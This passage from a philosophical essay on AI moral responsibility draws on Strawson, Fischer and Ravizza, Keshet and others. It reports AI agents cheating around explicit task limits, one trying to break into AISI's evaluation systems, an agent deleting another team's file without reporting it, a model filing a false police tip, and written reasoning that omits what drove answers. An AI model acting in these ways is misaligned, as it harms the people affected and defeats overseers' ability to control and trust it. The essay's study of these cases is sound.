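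*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' judgements fit any ranking of wrongs. The researchers gave five models pairs of short stories in which people violated different moral principles, and measured how likely each model was to pick one story as the worse. A model that rates *A* worse than *B* and *B* worse than *C* should rate *A* worse than *C*. If it rates *C* worse than *A* instead, it cannot be choosing by how serious the wrongs are. Each model judged twelve sets of stories, covering six levels of severity with the pairs in both orders. Across all five models, the preferred answers formed a ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. In only 8 sets did a model follow its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair.

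Sixty per cent is far better than chance. Seven principles make 21 pairs, so there are 2²¹ possible patterns of answers, of which only 7! = 5,040 form a ranking. A model answering at random would produce a ranking in about one of every 416 sets. The answers therefore have a good deal of structure, but some of it may have nothing to do with morality. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the ranking (or the way the answers failed to form one) changed when the researchers swapped only the order of the two stories. In one of these, Grok's ranking almost reversed, and physical harm fell from the worst wrong to the second-least bad. A tendency to pick whichever story came first could produce much the same result.

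GPT-5.2 did best. Its answers formed a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, and order had no effect in three of six comparisons. Averaging hid most of the problems. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's answers, four of the five models seemed to share nearly the same sensible ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For three of them, the pooled ranking matched none of the individual sets. The invented coding agent has the same problem, since its total stays at six while the cases that make up that total change.

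These models had to answer without reasoning first, but the evidence so far suggests that reasoning helps only a little. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models, changes to the prompt's format still flipped 19.4% of verdicts, compared with roughly 22% to 28% between structured formats for the ordinary models. All of these models are older, and current ones may well be steadier. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order of moral dilemmas also affected the judgements of professional philosophers, yet nobody exempts philosophers from blame. If receptivity required judgements to be free of every order effect, most people would fail to meet the standard.

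A model can also give steady verdicts without being receptive to reasons. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that its developers trained on moral argument. It held firm when they reordered the options, but it accepted the user's framing more often than before (7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%). It still sided with whichever party was telling the story in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. A model that gave the same verdict on everything would be perfectly steady but recognise no reasons. So researchers also need to vary details that ought to matter. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) does this with variations that are known to flip human judgements.

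*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) raises the further problem that many tests use ready-made scenarios with the morally relevant features already highlighted. An agent at work has to notice those features for itself. In Philadelphia, the model had a general assignment to perform example tasks on webpages and had to infer from the page that the form belonged to a murder inquiry.

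### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The obvious way to find out whether a person recognised a reason is to ask them. Models can also explain themselves, and many write out their reasoning before they act, but these explanations may leave out what produced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by slipping hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, did so 39% of the time.

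*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a similar finding in agents. AISI gave models hacking tasks with explicit limits and counted any attempt to succeed by going outside them. Every model tried to cheat in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). AISI had set up one task wrongly, which made it impossible to solve. A model attempting it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

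When the researchers asked about the cheating afterwards, fewer than half of the models' answers described it as wrong, and many described it as allowed. The models' written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. In some runs, however, the reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating before the model went ahead with it. If the text reflects what was going on in the model, these runs match the three lapses of the invented coding agent, because the model recognised a reason and did not act on it. They are probably the best published evidence that models sometimes do wrong with something like knowledge that they are doing so.

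Cases where the model writes nothing about the rules are harder to interpret. The model may not have registered the rules, or it may have registered them without saying so, as people often do. AISI accepts that some of the models may have misunderstood what was allowed, which could excuse a person. The model's own account is not enough to show whether it registered a rule, so researchers would have to vary the rule and see whether the behaviour changes with it, or look for a trace of the rule in the model's activations.

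### Cheating rates and reactivity

The judgement studies mostly concern receptivity, but how often agents cheat is evidence about reactivity. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing comparable figures for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

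| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), but they can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Even for Gemini 3.8 Flash, more than a third of runs involved no cheating. If it held back even once because it recognised a reason to, it meets Fischer and Ravizza's threshold, and its high rate of cheating doesn't excuse it. The differences between models matter more on Kokko's view, because an agent that almost never cheats may be much more responsive to reasons than one that usually does.

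Both readings assume that the agents refrained for a reason, but a cheating rate doesn't measure why they refrained. An agent may do the job properly because it never noticed the shortcut, or because training made it follow a fixed routine. A better test would compare pairs of tasks, such as running the shared-storage case once when another team is using the file and once when everyone has abandoned it. An agent that spares the file only when the other team is using it is reacting to that team's need, whereas one that spares it both times gets a perfect score for honesty but may not be responding to reasons at all.

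Kokko describes a system that mindlessly maximises its reward as a "partial agent", which has only one goal and so nothing to weigh against it. An agent that deletes a colleague's file to free up space looks much like a partial agent. Kokko suggests that highly capable agents may have to be more than this, because pursuing any goal in a complicated world takes flexible judgement about means and ends. AISI's results offer little support for that so far. More capable models were not consistently more or less likely to cheat, and the institute attributed the differences largely to how developers had trained them.

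### Which mechanism to test

Fischer and Ravizza admit they have no general rule for deciding when two actions come from the same mechanism, and they rely on intuition. Intuition works well enough for people, but it helps much less with a language model, which can play a judge, a tutor or a villain depending on a few lines of its prompt. The mechanism might be the weights, which are the same in every conversation. It might also be the weights together with a role, or the weights together with the whole prompt.

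The choice affects the verdict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva told models to decide who was at fault and then explain, the models put the blame on the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases. When the researchers supplied only the story, with no instruction to judge it, that figure dropped to 9.2%, and the models mostly gave support and practical advice. If the mechanism is the weights, it blames people or comforts them depending on the format of the request, which looks like poor receptivity. If the judge and the adviser are separate mechanisms, each may be perfectly regular. (A person might also be blunt on a jury and gentle with a friend, without being confused about right and wrong.)

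Treating each role as a separate mechanism therefore makes a model look more regular, but a mechanism can be defined too narrowly. If it includes the entire prompt and the random seed, it can produce only one output, and there is nothing left to vary. If it includes only the weights, then what the model does when told to play a liar also counts. It is probably best to hold the role and the general instructions fixed and vary the facts that supply reasons. For the false tip, that would mean giving Claude Haiku 4.5 the same assignment on a range of pages, such as a recipe search, a restaurant booking form and a police tip line, an experiment nobody has published. If it filled in all of them just as readily, the mechanism was not receptive to the reason that mattered. If it usually stopped at forms where a false entry could hurt somebody, then July 18 looks more like a lapse.

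### The objection from moral deference

Some philosophers think a model could pass all these tests and still only be repeating other people's moral judgements. Gudmunsen (2023) argues in *Artificial Moral Agency* that artificial systems can in principle respond to moral reasons, but that many of them are not responsible for what they do because they rely on moral deference, which means taking a moral view on someone else's word. If a man correctly believes that a business scheme is wrong, but only because his sister told him so, he may be unable to explain why it is wrong or to spot the same wrong in a different scheme.

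It is easy to see how this might apply to language models, which get their moral views from other people's writing and from the preferences of raters and developers. Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, writing with others in *Nature* in 2026, call the general difficulty the "facsimile problem": a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. (Some philosophers think that understanding a reason takes conscious experience, but one can raise the facsimile problem without assuming that.)

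People also learn most of their morality from others, so the fact that a model learned its morality second-hand is not enough to show that it doesn't respond to reasons. We usually say that a child has stopped merely repeating her parents when she can apply what they taught her to new situations, explain it, and sometimes use it to argue against them. Haas and colleagues propose adversarial tests for the same abilities in models. The existing evidence is mixed. If a model's verdict depends on whether the options are labelled with numbers or letters, it responds to reasons weakly at best. But a model that merely repeated what it had read would struggle with new stories, and the models' verdicts on new Reddit posts mostly stayed the same after trivial edits.

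Deference also seems to weaken the case for praise more than the case for blame. If the man stays out of the scheme only because his sister disapproves, he deserves less credit than someone who sees for himself that it would ruin its customers. But if he believes her that it is wrong and joins anyway, having taken the belief from her hardly excuses him. A model that had learned only from other people's writing that one should not lie to the police would similarly know enough to rule out the excuse of ignorance, provided it registered what the form was for.

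Gudmunsen's deeper worry is about autonomy. A system that gets all its moral views from its designers may respond to moral reasons only by following the designers' judgement, in which case its responses are not really its own. The man with the sister can at least decide whether to trust her using values he didn't get from her. It is much less clear what a language model could use to assess its training, since whatever it used would also come from that training.

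## Reactive attitudes and membership of the moral community

Fischer and Ravizza start by asking what an agent must be like before anyone can blame it. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson started instead with the people who do the blaming and what they feel when others treat them well or badly. He thought that philosophers arguing about determinism had largely lost sight of these feelings. Many of those who now ask whether a machine can be a fitting target of blame use his framework, though they reach very different answers.

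### The demand for good will

If a man treads on someone's hand by accident while trying to help, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt. But the contempt would cause a kind of resentment that the accident would not. Strawson takes this to show how much people care about others' attitudes towards them, apart from how others' actions affect them. In nearly all our dealings we demand some degree of good will, and we feel resentment when someone shows us ill will or indifference instead. Indignation is the same reaction on behalf of someone else, and guilt is its counterpart when we fail to show good will ourselves.

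An excuse, such as "she didn't know" or "somebody pushed her", removes resentment by showing that the injury did not come from ill will. We still expect good will from her. When we learn instead that the person is a small child or suffers from severe delusions, we exempt them, which means we stop demanding good will, at least in full, because we no longer see them as able to meet that demand.

We tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards people we exempt, seeing them as people to manage, treat, train or avoid. This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but it cannot include resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. Strawson writes of someone seen entirely in this way that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". The opposite is the participant attitude, which we have towards people in our ordinary relationships with them. The two can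 mix. Parents of young children, for example, treat a child partly as responsible in the course of making her so. We can also look at a normal adult objectively for a while, out of curiosity, for reasons of policy or as a rest from "the strains of involvement".

Anthropic responded to the false tip in Philadelphia by retraining and restricting the model, which is about as objective as a response can be. The police took a participant attitude towards the company, not the model. On Strawson's account, Anthropic could have taken the objective attitude because the model is exempt from participant attitudes, or because retraining it was more useful than quarrelling with it.

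### Why determinism is meant to be beside the point

Strawson points out that we never exempt people because their behaviour is determined. We exempt a toddler because she cannot yet take part in adult relationships, and it would be absurd to describe her growing up as a gradual change from determined to undetermined behaviour. If determinism is true, it is true of everyone, so it cannot set the toddler apart. Determinism also does not imply that all of us are deluded or that nobody ever means harm.

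Strawson also thinks that we could not give up the reactive attitudes even if a theory told us to, because our commitment to ordinary human relationships goes too deep. If we did have the choice, in his view, it would be sensible to decide by considering what human life would gain or lose, and whether determinism is true would be irrelevant. We can criticise particular reactions as unfair or excessive, but he thinks the practice as a whole neither needs nor allows a justification from outside.

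The first argument depends too much on the idea of abnormality. Strawson is right that abnormality cannot be everyone's condition, but incapacity can be. If a disease left all adults with the understanding of a two-year-old, that level would be normal, and it would still make no sense to resent anyone. A sceptic can therefore reply that determinism deprives everyone of some capacity that blame requires, and this reply needs an answer on its merits. The second argument may show that we cannot stop blaming each other, but not that doing so is fair. It also gives little reason to extend blame to machines, since the commitment Strawson thinks we cannot give up is to relationships with other human beings.

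On his account, someone who wants to exempt an AI model from responsibility still has to show that it cannot take part in the kind of relationship in which resentment makes sense, and pointing to its training is not enough.

### Whether a community can be wrong about whom it blames

Strawson's readers disagree about whether being responsible is anything more than being held responsible by others. On one reading it is not, so there is no further fact for others to get right or wrong. Mark Coeckelbergh's proposal of "virtual" responsibility, as Gogoshin (2021) describes it in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, comes close to this. People ascribe agency and responsibility to each other based on how others appear to them, and Coeckelbergh thinks they should treat robots the same way. On the other reading, the target of blame must have certain capacities, so a whole community can be mistaken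 in blaming something.

Holding someone responsible does not seem to be enough to make them responsible. Courts in medieval France tried pigs for killing children and hanged some of them. If holding the pigs responsible was enough to make them so, they stopped being responsible only when people changed their minds. Smith and Vickers (2021) give another example in *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*. Someone with a severe but invisible developmental disability injures another person, who resents it. On learning of the disability, the injured person would conclude that the resentment had been misplaced all along. That seems right, and it is hard to explain unless facts about the person blamed matter. But the practice of blame may still determine which facts matter, which is roughly Smith and Vickers's view.

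### Smith and Vickers's test

Smith and Vickers wrote before the present generation of language models, and they thought that an AI capable of meeting their standard was a distant prospect. Any responsible AI, they argue, would be joining a moral community that already exists, so it should have to meet the standard that humans meet. They list three core capacities that full members of the community need:

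1. The capacity to have reactive attitudes.
2. The capacity to see other people's reactive attitudes as demands for a certain kind of treatment or regard.
3. The capacity to respond to those attitudes.

Anything that lacks one of these capacities is exempt. Smith and Vickers specify the capacities using the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi's idea that membership requires whatever capacities are "statistically ordinary" in the actual community. If human emotions were very different, we would presumably expect different things of each other and exempt different people. Because empathy is ordinary among humans, Smith and Vickers count psychopaths as exempt, even those who imitate it well.

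An AI is then morally responsible if people are disposed to respond to it with reactive attitudes and it really has the ordinary core capacities. Smith and Vickers apply this to two kinds of AI. What they call weak AI imitates human behaviour but has no inner life or will. It cannot show ill will, so resenting it is like resenting a coffee table after banging a knee on it, even if the system replies convincingly to someone's rage. Strong AI behaves like a normal agent and has an inner life. It qualifies only if that inner life includes the right emotions, because they think resentment without emotion would not be resentment. Winston, an AI assistant in Dan Brown's novel *Origin*, does not meet this condition. It arranges its owner's murder because that is the most effective publicity for his announcement, and it lacks the empathy to grasp what is wrong with the plan.

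Smith and Vickers consider the objection that weak AI might become so common that its capacities would count as ordinary. They reply that if 55% of the world's population were three or younger, we still would not blame a three-year-old for murder. This is convincing but awkward for the appeal to statistics, because a three-year-old's capacities would be the ordinary ones in that world. Three-year-olds are exempt, however many of them there are, because they cannot properly understand a demand for good will or respond to it. So responsibility seems to depend on these core capacities, which a machine might have without being much like an average human. If so, Smith and Vickers need a reason for requiring emotion other than the fact that humans have it.

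Deborah Tollefsen argues that we can rightly blame a collective, such as a tobacco company that lied about cigarettes, because it can show ill will and has procedures for considering criticism. This makes it harder to defend the view that a machine must have feelings to be blamed. If procedures are enough for a company, it isn't obvious why a machine should need feelings. One answer is that a company is made up of people who do have feelings, and some philosophers think a group can feel remorse in its own right.

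### A model that apologises

Suppose a coding agent deletes a file that another team needed, and an angry user tells it so. Current models can apologise, restore the file from a backup, and, for the rest of the job, check who owns a file before deleting it.

The test's first condition is probably met, since people do get angry at chatbots, although surveys would be needed to establish how often they really blame them. The agent also seems to have the third core capacity, since it changed what it was doing in response to the user's anger. One could test for the second capacity by blaming the agent for something it did not do. Somebody who understands blame as a demand will consider whether they met it, and will apologise for a file they deleted but not for one a colleague deleted. A model that apologised equally for both would be reacting to the angry tone. This is a serious possibility, because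 training on human ratings tends to make models agree with their users.

The first core capacity is the hardest to test for. Smith and Vickers suggest borrowing a rule from research on octopuses, which is to ascribe human-like capacities only when nothing else can explain the behaviour. The rule suits octopuses partly because they can't learn from human descriptions of regret. A language model has processed an enormous number of human apologies, which could always explain a good apology from the model, so nothing it wrote could pass the test even if it did have feelings. Smith and Vickers criticise a rival test by John Sullins, which depends on whether a robot's behaviour forces us to see it as intentional, on the grounds that nothing could force us while competing explanations are available. The same objection applies to the octopus rule.

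They also assume that we cannot look inside an AI any more than inside our neighbours. But engineers can record and alter a model's activations. This would not directly reveal whether the model feels anything, but it might show whether the apology depends on some representation of the harm done or only on signs that the user is annoyed.

The division into weak and strong AI leaves little room for language models. Smith and Vickers say that there is by definition "nothing going on inside" weak AI, but language models may well have internal states that function as beliefs, and nobody knows whether they have experiences. A system could conceivably have states that do what resentment and guilt do in people, but without any feeling. (Dong An's 2026 article in *AI and Society* is about artificial reactive attitudes.) Smith and Vickers would exempt such a system from responsibility. Whether they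 would be right depends largely on whether responsibility requires consciousness, which is a separate dispute.

Even a sincere apology from a model might not achieve much. Strawson thinks asking for forgiveness is partly admitting that one's attitude deserved resentment and partly renouncing it for the future. But in a new conversation, with no stored memory of the old one, the agent would be as likely to delete the file as before. Strawson does allow that one may renounce the attitude only for "the immediate future", which the agent could perhaps manage. Still, it would be difficult to keep forgiving a person who apologised every morning and had forgotten it by the next, and we might well start to think of them as exempt.

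### Responsible in some senses and not others

Smith and Vickers treat responsibility as a single status. Tigard's *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) instead starts from Shoemaker's three senses of responsibility, which depend on an agent's character, judgements and regard for others. A machine might have only one of these features, and would then be responsible only in that sense. Tigard does not conclude that machines are full members of the moral community. His follow-up, *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), accepts that AI is too different in kind from humans to bear the same sorts of responsibility. He locates responsibility primarily in the human community, even if that community now contains artificial agents.

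In *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, Tollon (2022) exempts AI from all three of the same senses of responsibility. An act is attributable to an agent only if it expresses what the agent cares about, and Tollon argues that AI systems care about nothing and that any values they represent come from the people who designed and deployed them. They are not answerable because answerability requires justifying an output, and they can at most explain how it came about. They are not accountable because they cannot weigh other people's interests, and so cannot show poor regard for them.

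The argument about answerability is now the most dated. Tollon was thinking of systems such as medical diagnostic tools. Today's language models readily produce justifications but are bad at explaining how they reached an answer, as when reasoning models fail to mention the hint that changed it. Tollon also discusses Tigard's more modest "technological answerability", which a system has if it can recognise that someone wants an answer and give a useful one. A streaming service, for example, might tell a viewer why it recommended a programme. That would be worth having, but a system could do it without having judged anything to be right.

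Tollon's point about accountability has held up better. If their written reasoning is a guide, the agents that knowingly cheated in AISI's tests had at least considered a rule. It is less clear that they gave any weight to the people the rule was meant to protect.

### Gogoshin's rule-abiding robots

Gogoshin reaches a far more inclusive conclusion by arguing that the standards we apply to each other are lower than philosophers suppose. If a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match, the friend may find out and resent it. The sting of that resentment gives the man a reason to keep his promises in future, but it is not what made breaking this one wrong. He may become perfectly reliable merely to avoid resentment, and the friend would probably never know, because we seldom ask people why they did the right thing. In Gogoshin's view, then, we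 use praise and blame to train people to behave well, but we cannot use them to check or directly improve people's reasons.

If our practices require members to behave reliably in line with moral norms, the capacity to do so is the threshold for responsibility. A robot with this capacity would be responsible and belong to the moral community, even if it had no inner life. Gogoshin reserves the term "moral autonomy" for the higher achievement of acting on moral reasons for their own sake, and suspects that many human members never achieve it.

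Strawson's own example counts against this picture of our practices. A man who treads on someone's hand by accident may make the same movement as a man who does it out of contempt, yet we react to them very differently. Courts distinguish murder from manslaughter on similar grounds. Gogoshin accepts that theories of blame make such distinctions, but replies that our practices cannot apply them well enough because we cannot observe motives. But even if we often misjudge people's motives, it doesn't follow that we are judging only their behaviour.

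Gogoshin's threshold also has the strange implication that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity for responsible agency, although we treat them as responsible. Applied to Gray Swan's cheating rates, it would make GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least, a good candidate for responsibility, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated most, might well be exempt. A model would then be less blameworthy for cheating the more often it cheated. Fischer and Ravizza's much lower threshold for reactivity avoids this result.

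Gogoshin concedes that robots cannot feel guilty and that nobody can really forgive them, so blaming them would create a "blame vacuum". One reply is that an agent can be responsible even if actively blaming it is never appropriate. Another is that the moral community already includes people who give those they injure little satisfaction, such as some of those struggling with addiction. Gogoshin wants "alternative accountability structures" for such people, meaning institutions that would help wrongdoers make amends or do it on their behalf, and these could cover robots too. This may be good policy, but it looks more like how we treat people we have partly exempted than how we treat full members.

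Good behaviour may not be enough for equal membership of the moral community. In Ho's *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, Jane falls on some stairs and a stranger, Charlie, walks past without showing concern. Jane can resent this because both take part in human relationships, which give people reasons to help and to express their feelings. Ho argues that robots without consciousness or feelings lack some of these reasons, even if they behave as well as humans do, and that they are also less suited to blaming us.

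Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, takes the opposite view, arguing that an AI with sufficiently sophisticated functioning can be an appropriate object of reactive attitudes such as love, and therefore of moral concern, without being conscious. The argument mainly concerns how we should treat AI, and does not directly show that AI can deserve blame. We love babies without thinking that they could deserve resentment. Strawson's objective attitude also allows some kinds of love, though not the kind that two adults feel for each other. The argument would therefore support blaming an AI only if the love were of that mutual kind, or if there were a separate reason to think that resentment is also appropriate.

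### Anger at a machine

People can be angry at a machine without making a mistake. In one of Tollon's examples, a phone shows an error just as its owner is about to order running shoes on special offer, and the offer has ended by the time the phone works again. Anger at having a goal frustrated fits the situation, because the phone did frustrate it. Tollon contrasts this with "agential anger", a complaint that another agent failed to take one's interests into account, which comes with an urge to retaliate. Agential anger fits only a target that can consider those interests and understand the complaint. The phone can do neither, so agential anger at it would be misplaced.

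A student whose AI agent deleted her thesis could likewise be furious that the work was gone. On Tollon's view, she would be wrong to feel that the agent had slighted her, though she might have a real complaint against the company that released it. Knowing that the feeling was mistaken might not make it go away, since judging an emotion to be unfitting affects it only indirectly.

People who suffer more serious harm also have to work out what happened to them. We normally do this partly by adjusting our feelings towards whoever caused the harm as we learn more about their motives and character. Rebera (2024), in *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents*, argues that AI agents can disrupt this process. Suppose the Philadelphia detectives had believed the false tip and told a victim's family that there was a new witness. The family might have felt hope, and then fury at a cruel hoaxer. They could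 have let most of the fury go if the hoaxer turned out to be a child, or kept it if the hoaxer was a malicious adult. If they learned that it was a language model carrying out a made-up exercise, they might not know what to feel, or towards whom. Rebera calls this a "hermeneutic harm", which affects how victims make sense of what they have suffered and adds to the original injury. It can occur whether or not anyone is responsible, so establishing that the company was to blame would not necessarily put it right.

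## The view that responsibility needs consciousness or commitments of one's own

Someone who learned that a language model had written the false tip might conclude that nobody had really told the police anything, since the model didn't mean what it wrote. Several philosophers and engineers hold more developed versions of this view, some because they think models have no commitments of their own, and others because they think models have no feelings. On either view, a model is exempt from blame whether or not determinism is true.

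### Keshet's argument from commitment

Joseph Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models fail even the conditions that compatibilists set for responsibility. Keshet is an engineer at the Technion in Israel, and the paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It concerns transformers, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. The argument has five steps:

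1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency.
2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.
3. Such agency is the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither of the things named in step 2, so they lack free will of this kind.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

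The first premise relies on the difference between deliberately deceiving someone and hurting someone during an epileptic seizure. The deceiver has committed herself to a course of action, which others can ask her to defend or disown, while the person having the seizure has not committed himself to anything.

Intentionality, in the second premise, is the philosophical term for aboutness and has no special connection with intending to act. When a woman sees a dog in a yard and thinks "there is a dog in the yard", her thought is about the dog and means something to her. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer's display of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way. If the room is at 15°C, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. Keshet calls the woman's aboutness intrinsic and the thermometer's derived. Self-attributed action means taking what one does as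 one's own. For example, someone who makes a promise knows that she has committed herself, can tell later whether she kept the promise, and can admit it if she didn't.

The third premise makes the argument compatibilist. On this account, free will means acting for reasons and regarding one's actions as one's own, so it is compatible with determinism, and an AI can't gain it by choosing tokens at random.

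The argument then depends almost entirely on the fourth premise. Keshet argues that a model learns only which tokens tend to occur together. He cites John Searle, who argued in 1980 that following rules for manipulating symbols does not amount to understanding them, and Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 how symbols could acquire meaning if only other symbols define them. Someone who knew no Chinese, for example, could not learn it from a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Keshet also thinks that nothing in the computation amounts to endorsing an output, even in models that reason in steps, because they select among candidate answers by likelihood, consistency or an outside score.

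### Training on a model's own outputs

Training by reward works on the model's own attempts, so Keshet is wrong that sampling plays no part in training. The claim does hold for pretraining, which uses only text that already exists. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the goal of training by reward as maximising *J*(θ) = E[*R*(*x*, *y*)], the expected reward for an attempt *y* at a task *x*, where *y* is sampled from the model with weights θ.

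One common method depends on sampling, because the algorithm compares several attempts the model makes at the same task. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a maths problem and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right attempt a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the first attempt more probable and the others less probable.

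The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 partly in this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a late stage of training that aimed to improve helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that an earlier version, R1-Zero, skipped the usual stage of imitating example answers. The grader also does not have to show the model how to reach an answer. In the experiments of *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a correctly formatted attempt scored 1 if its final symbol was right and 0 otherwise, with no credit for the steps in between, so any new strategy had to come from the training itself.

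Keshet is therefore wrong that these models learn without generating anything themselves. He is also wrong that their training takes no account of truth, at least where a grader checks the answers. But this falls far short of showing that they have commitments. A dog learns from the results of its own behaviour when its owner rewards it with treats, and nobody thinks the dog has made a commitment. The correction removes one of Keshet's reasons for the fourth premise but does not settle whether the premise is true.

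### Meaning for the system itself

Harnad's worry has also lost some of its force now that models work as agents. A coding agent that writes a faulty program gets an error message, and what it does next depends on that message. Its symbols are therefore connected to something besides more text, if only to a computer's file system. Keshet argues that models that process images and sound often neglect those inputs in favour of text, but he doesn't discuss agents that receive the results of their own actions. Such an agent is in one respect more like the woman than the thermometer. A broken thermometer goes on displaying 22°C, but an agent that expects to find a file can revise its plan if the file is missing.

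Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, would see this as at least the beginning of belief. Keshet answers that matching a thinker's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful for the system. This answers behaviourists better than functionalists, who also care how a system's internal states cause one another. List would add that low-level and agent-level descriptions can both be true, so Keshet can't show that a model is unresponsive to reasons by pointing to the statistical correlations that govern its behaviour.

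Keshet needs a sense in which the woman's thought means something to her but no state of a present model means anything to the model. The obvious candidate is experience. He notes that the thermometer "does not experience or understand temperature", although he stays neutral on what intrinsic intentionality consists in. If the missing feature is experience, the argument from commitment depends on a further argument that responsibility needs consciousness. If it is something else, it's unclear how anyone could find out whether a model has it.

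### Weak commitment or none

Keshet also argues that models contradict themselves. A model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, and in another produce a justification for breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) explains that this would matter because, under very different kinds of ethical theory, an agent's moral commitments should not vary arbitrarily between equivalent situations.

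The example does not yet show an inconsistency. A person can believe in keeping promises and still defend a man who missed a dinner to take his neighbour to hospital. A model given both of its statements in the same conversation can also try to reconcile them, often competently. Without stored memory, it can't detect a conflict between separate conversations, but that looks more like amnesia than like having no view.

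Research on whether language models have moral commitments of their own is mixed. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that recovered broad moral categories from models' activations, which suggests some stable internal structure. It also cites findings of "moral hypocrisy", where a model's verdicts on concrete cases don't match the principles it states, and of "moral mimicry", where a model's justifications change with the user's apparent identity.

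Hypocrisy does not exempt anyone from responsibility. A man who preaches honesty and cheats on his taxes has at best a weak commitment to honesty, and people blame him more because of the preaching. Mimicry is a stronger objection to holding a model responsible, because a view that always changes to suit the listener is hardly a view at all. One could try to tell weak commitment from none by having a model state a principle and then pressing the model to abandon it, for instance by having the user object or by offering a better score for dropping it. Unlike a model with no commitment, one with a weak commitment would sometimes keep to the principle under this pressure.

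Keshet's first premise also requires less than a consistent morality. The deceiver counts as committed because she has adopted a course of action, even if her commitment is defective. An AI agent that keeps to a plan for hours, works around obstacles and checks its own progress seems to have something similar, at least until the task ends.

The best compatibilist reason for exempting present models from responsibility is probably that they do not own the mechanisms behind their actions. Fischer and Ravizza think that people make these mechanisms their own partly by coming to see themselves as fair targets of blame. A model that accepts blame for deleting a file usually keeps no trace of this in its next conversation. This argument requires no claim about meaning or experience, but it would weaken if developers gave models lasting memories and the models acted on what they had taken responsibility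 for.

### Who answers for what a chatbot asserts

If models can't commit themselves, it is unclear how to understand their assertions and promises. Someone who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays is responsible to that friend in particular for the claim being true. Guido Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that chatbots' statements create the same expectation, but nobody can meet it.

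Most of the philosophers Löhr discusses treat the chatbot as a proxy through which a company or an engineer speaks. Löhr agrees that if a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and gets socks, Amazon owes the apology. But he imagines a future Alexa that keeps learning in its owner's home. Its owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes back to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect, and they can neither predict nor control what the assistant learns, so Löhr thinks it would be wrong to resent them. He concludes that we must either extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots or accept that chatbots don't really assert or promise anything, in which case we have no words for what they do. He prefers the first option.

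The false tip supports part of this argument. The proxy view implies that Anthropic told the Philadelphia police it recalled seeing someone who matched a description, but Anthropic plainly did not do that. The company has to answer for letting its model submit the form, but not for lying as a witness.

The oven example is less convincing, because Amazon would have chosen to sell an assistant that agrees to requests it may not carry out, and its customers could fairly complain about that. Companies also have more control over current models than over Löhr's Alexa, since the weights normally stay fixed during use. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Its ruling concerned legal responsibility,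 but the moral case against the airline looks much the same.

Löhr's second option is also less mysterious than he makes it sound. When a railway timetable contains a misprint, nobody has lied, but passengers still understand what it means to rely on the timetable and know whom to complain to. If a chatbot's sentences are like timetable entries, the company is responsible for how reliable they are, and the only thing missing is a speaker who gave their word. That absence may matter much more to people who use a chatbot as a companion than to people who use one to look up train times.

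### Véliz's moral zombies

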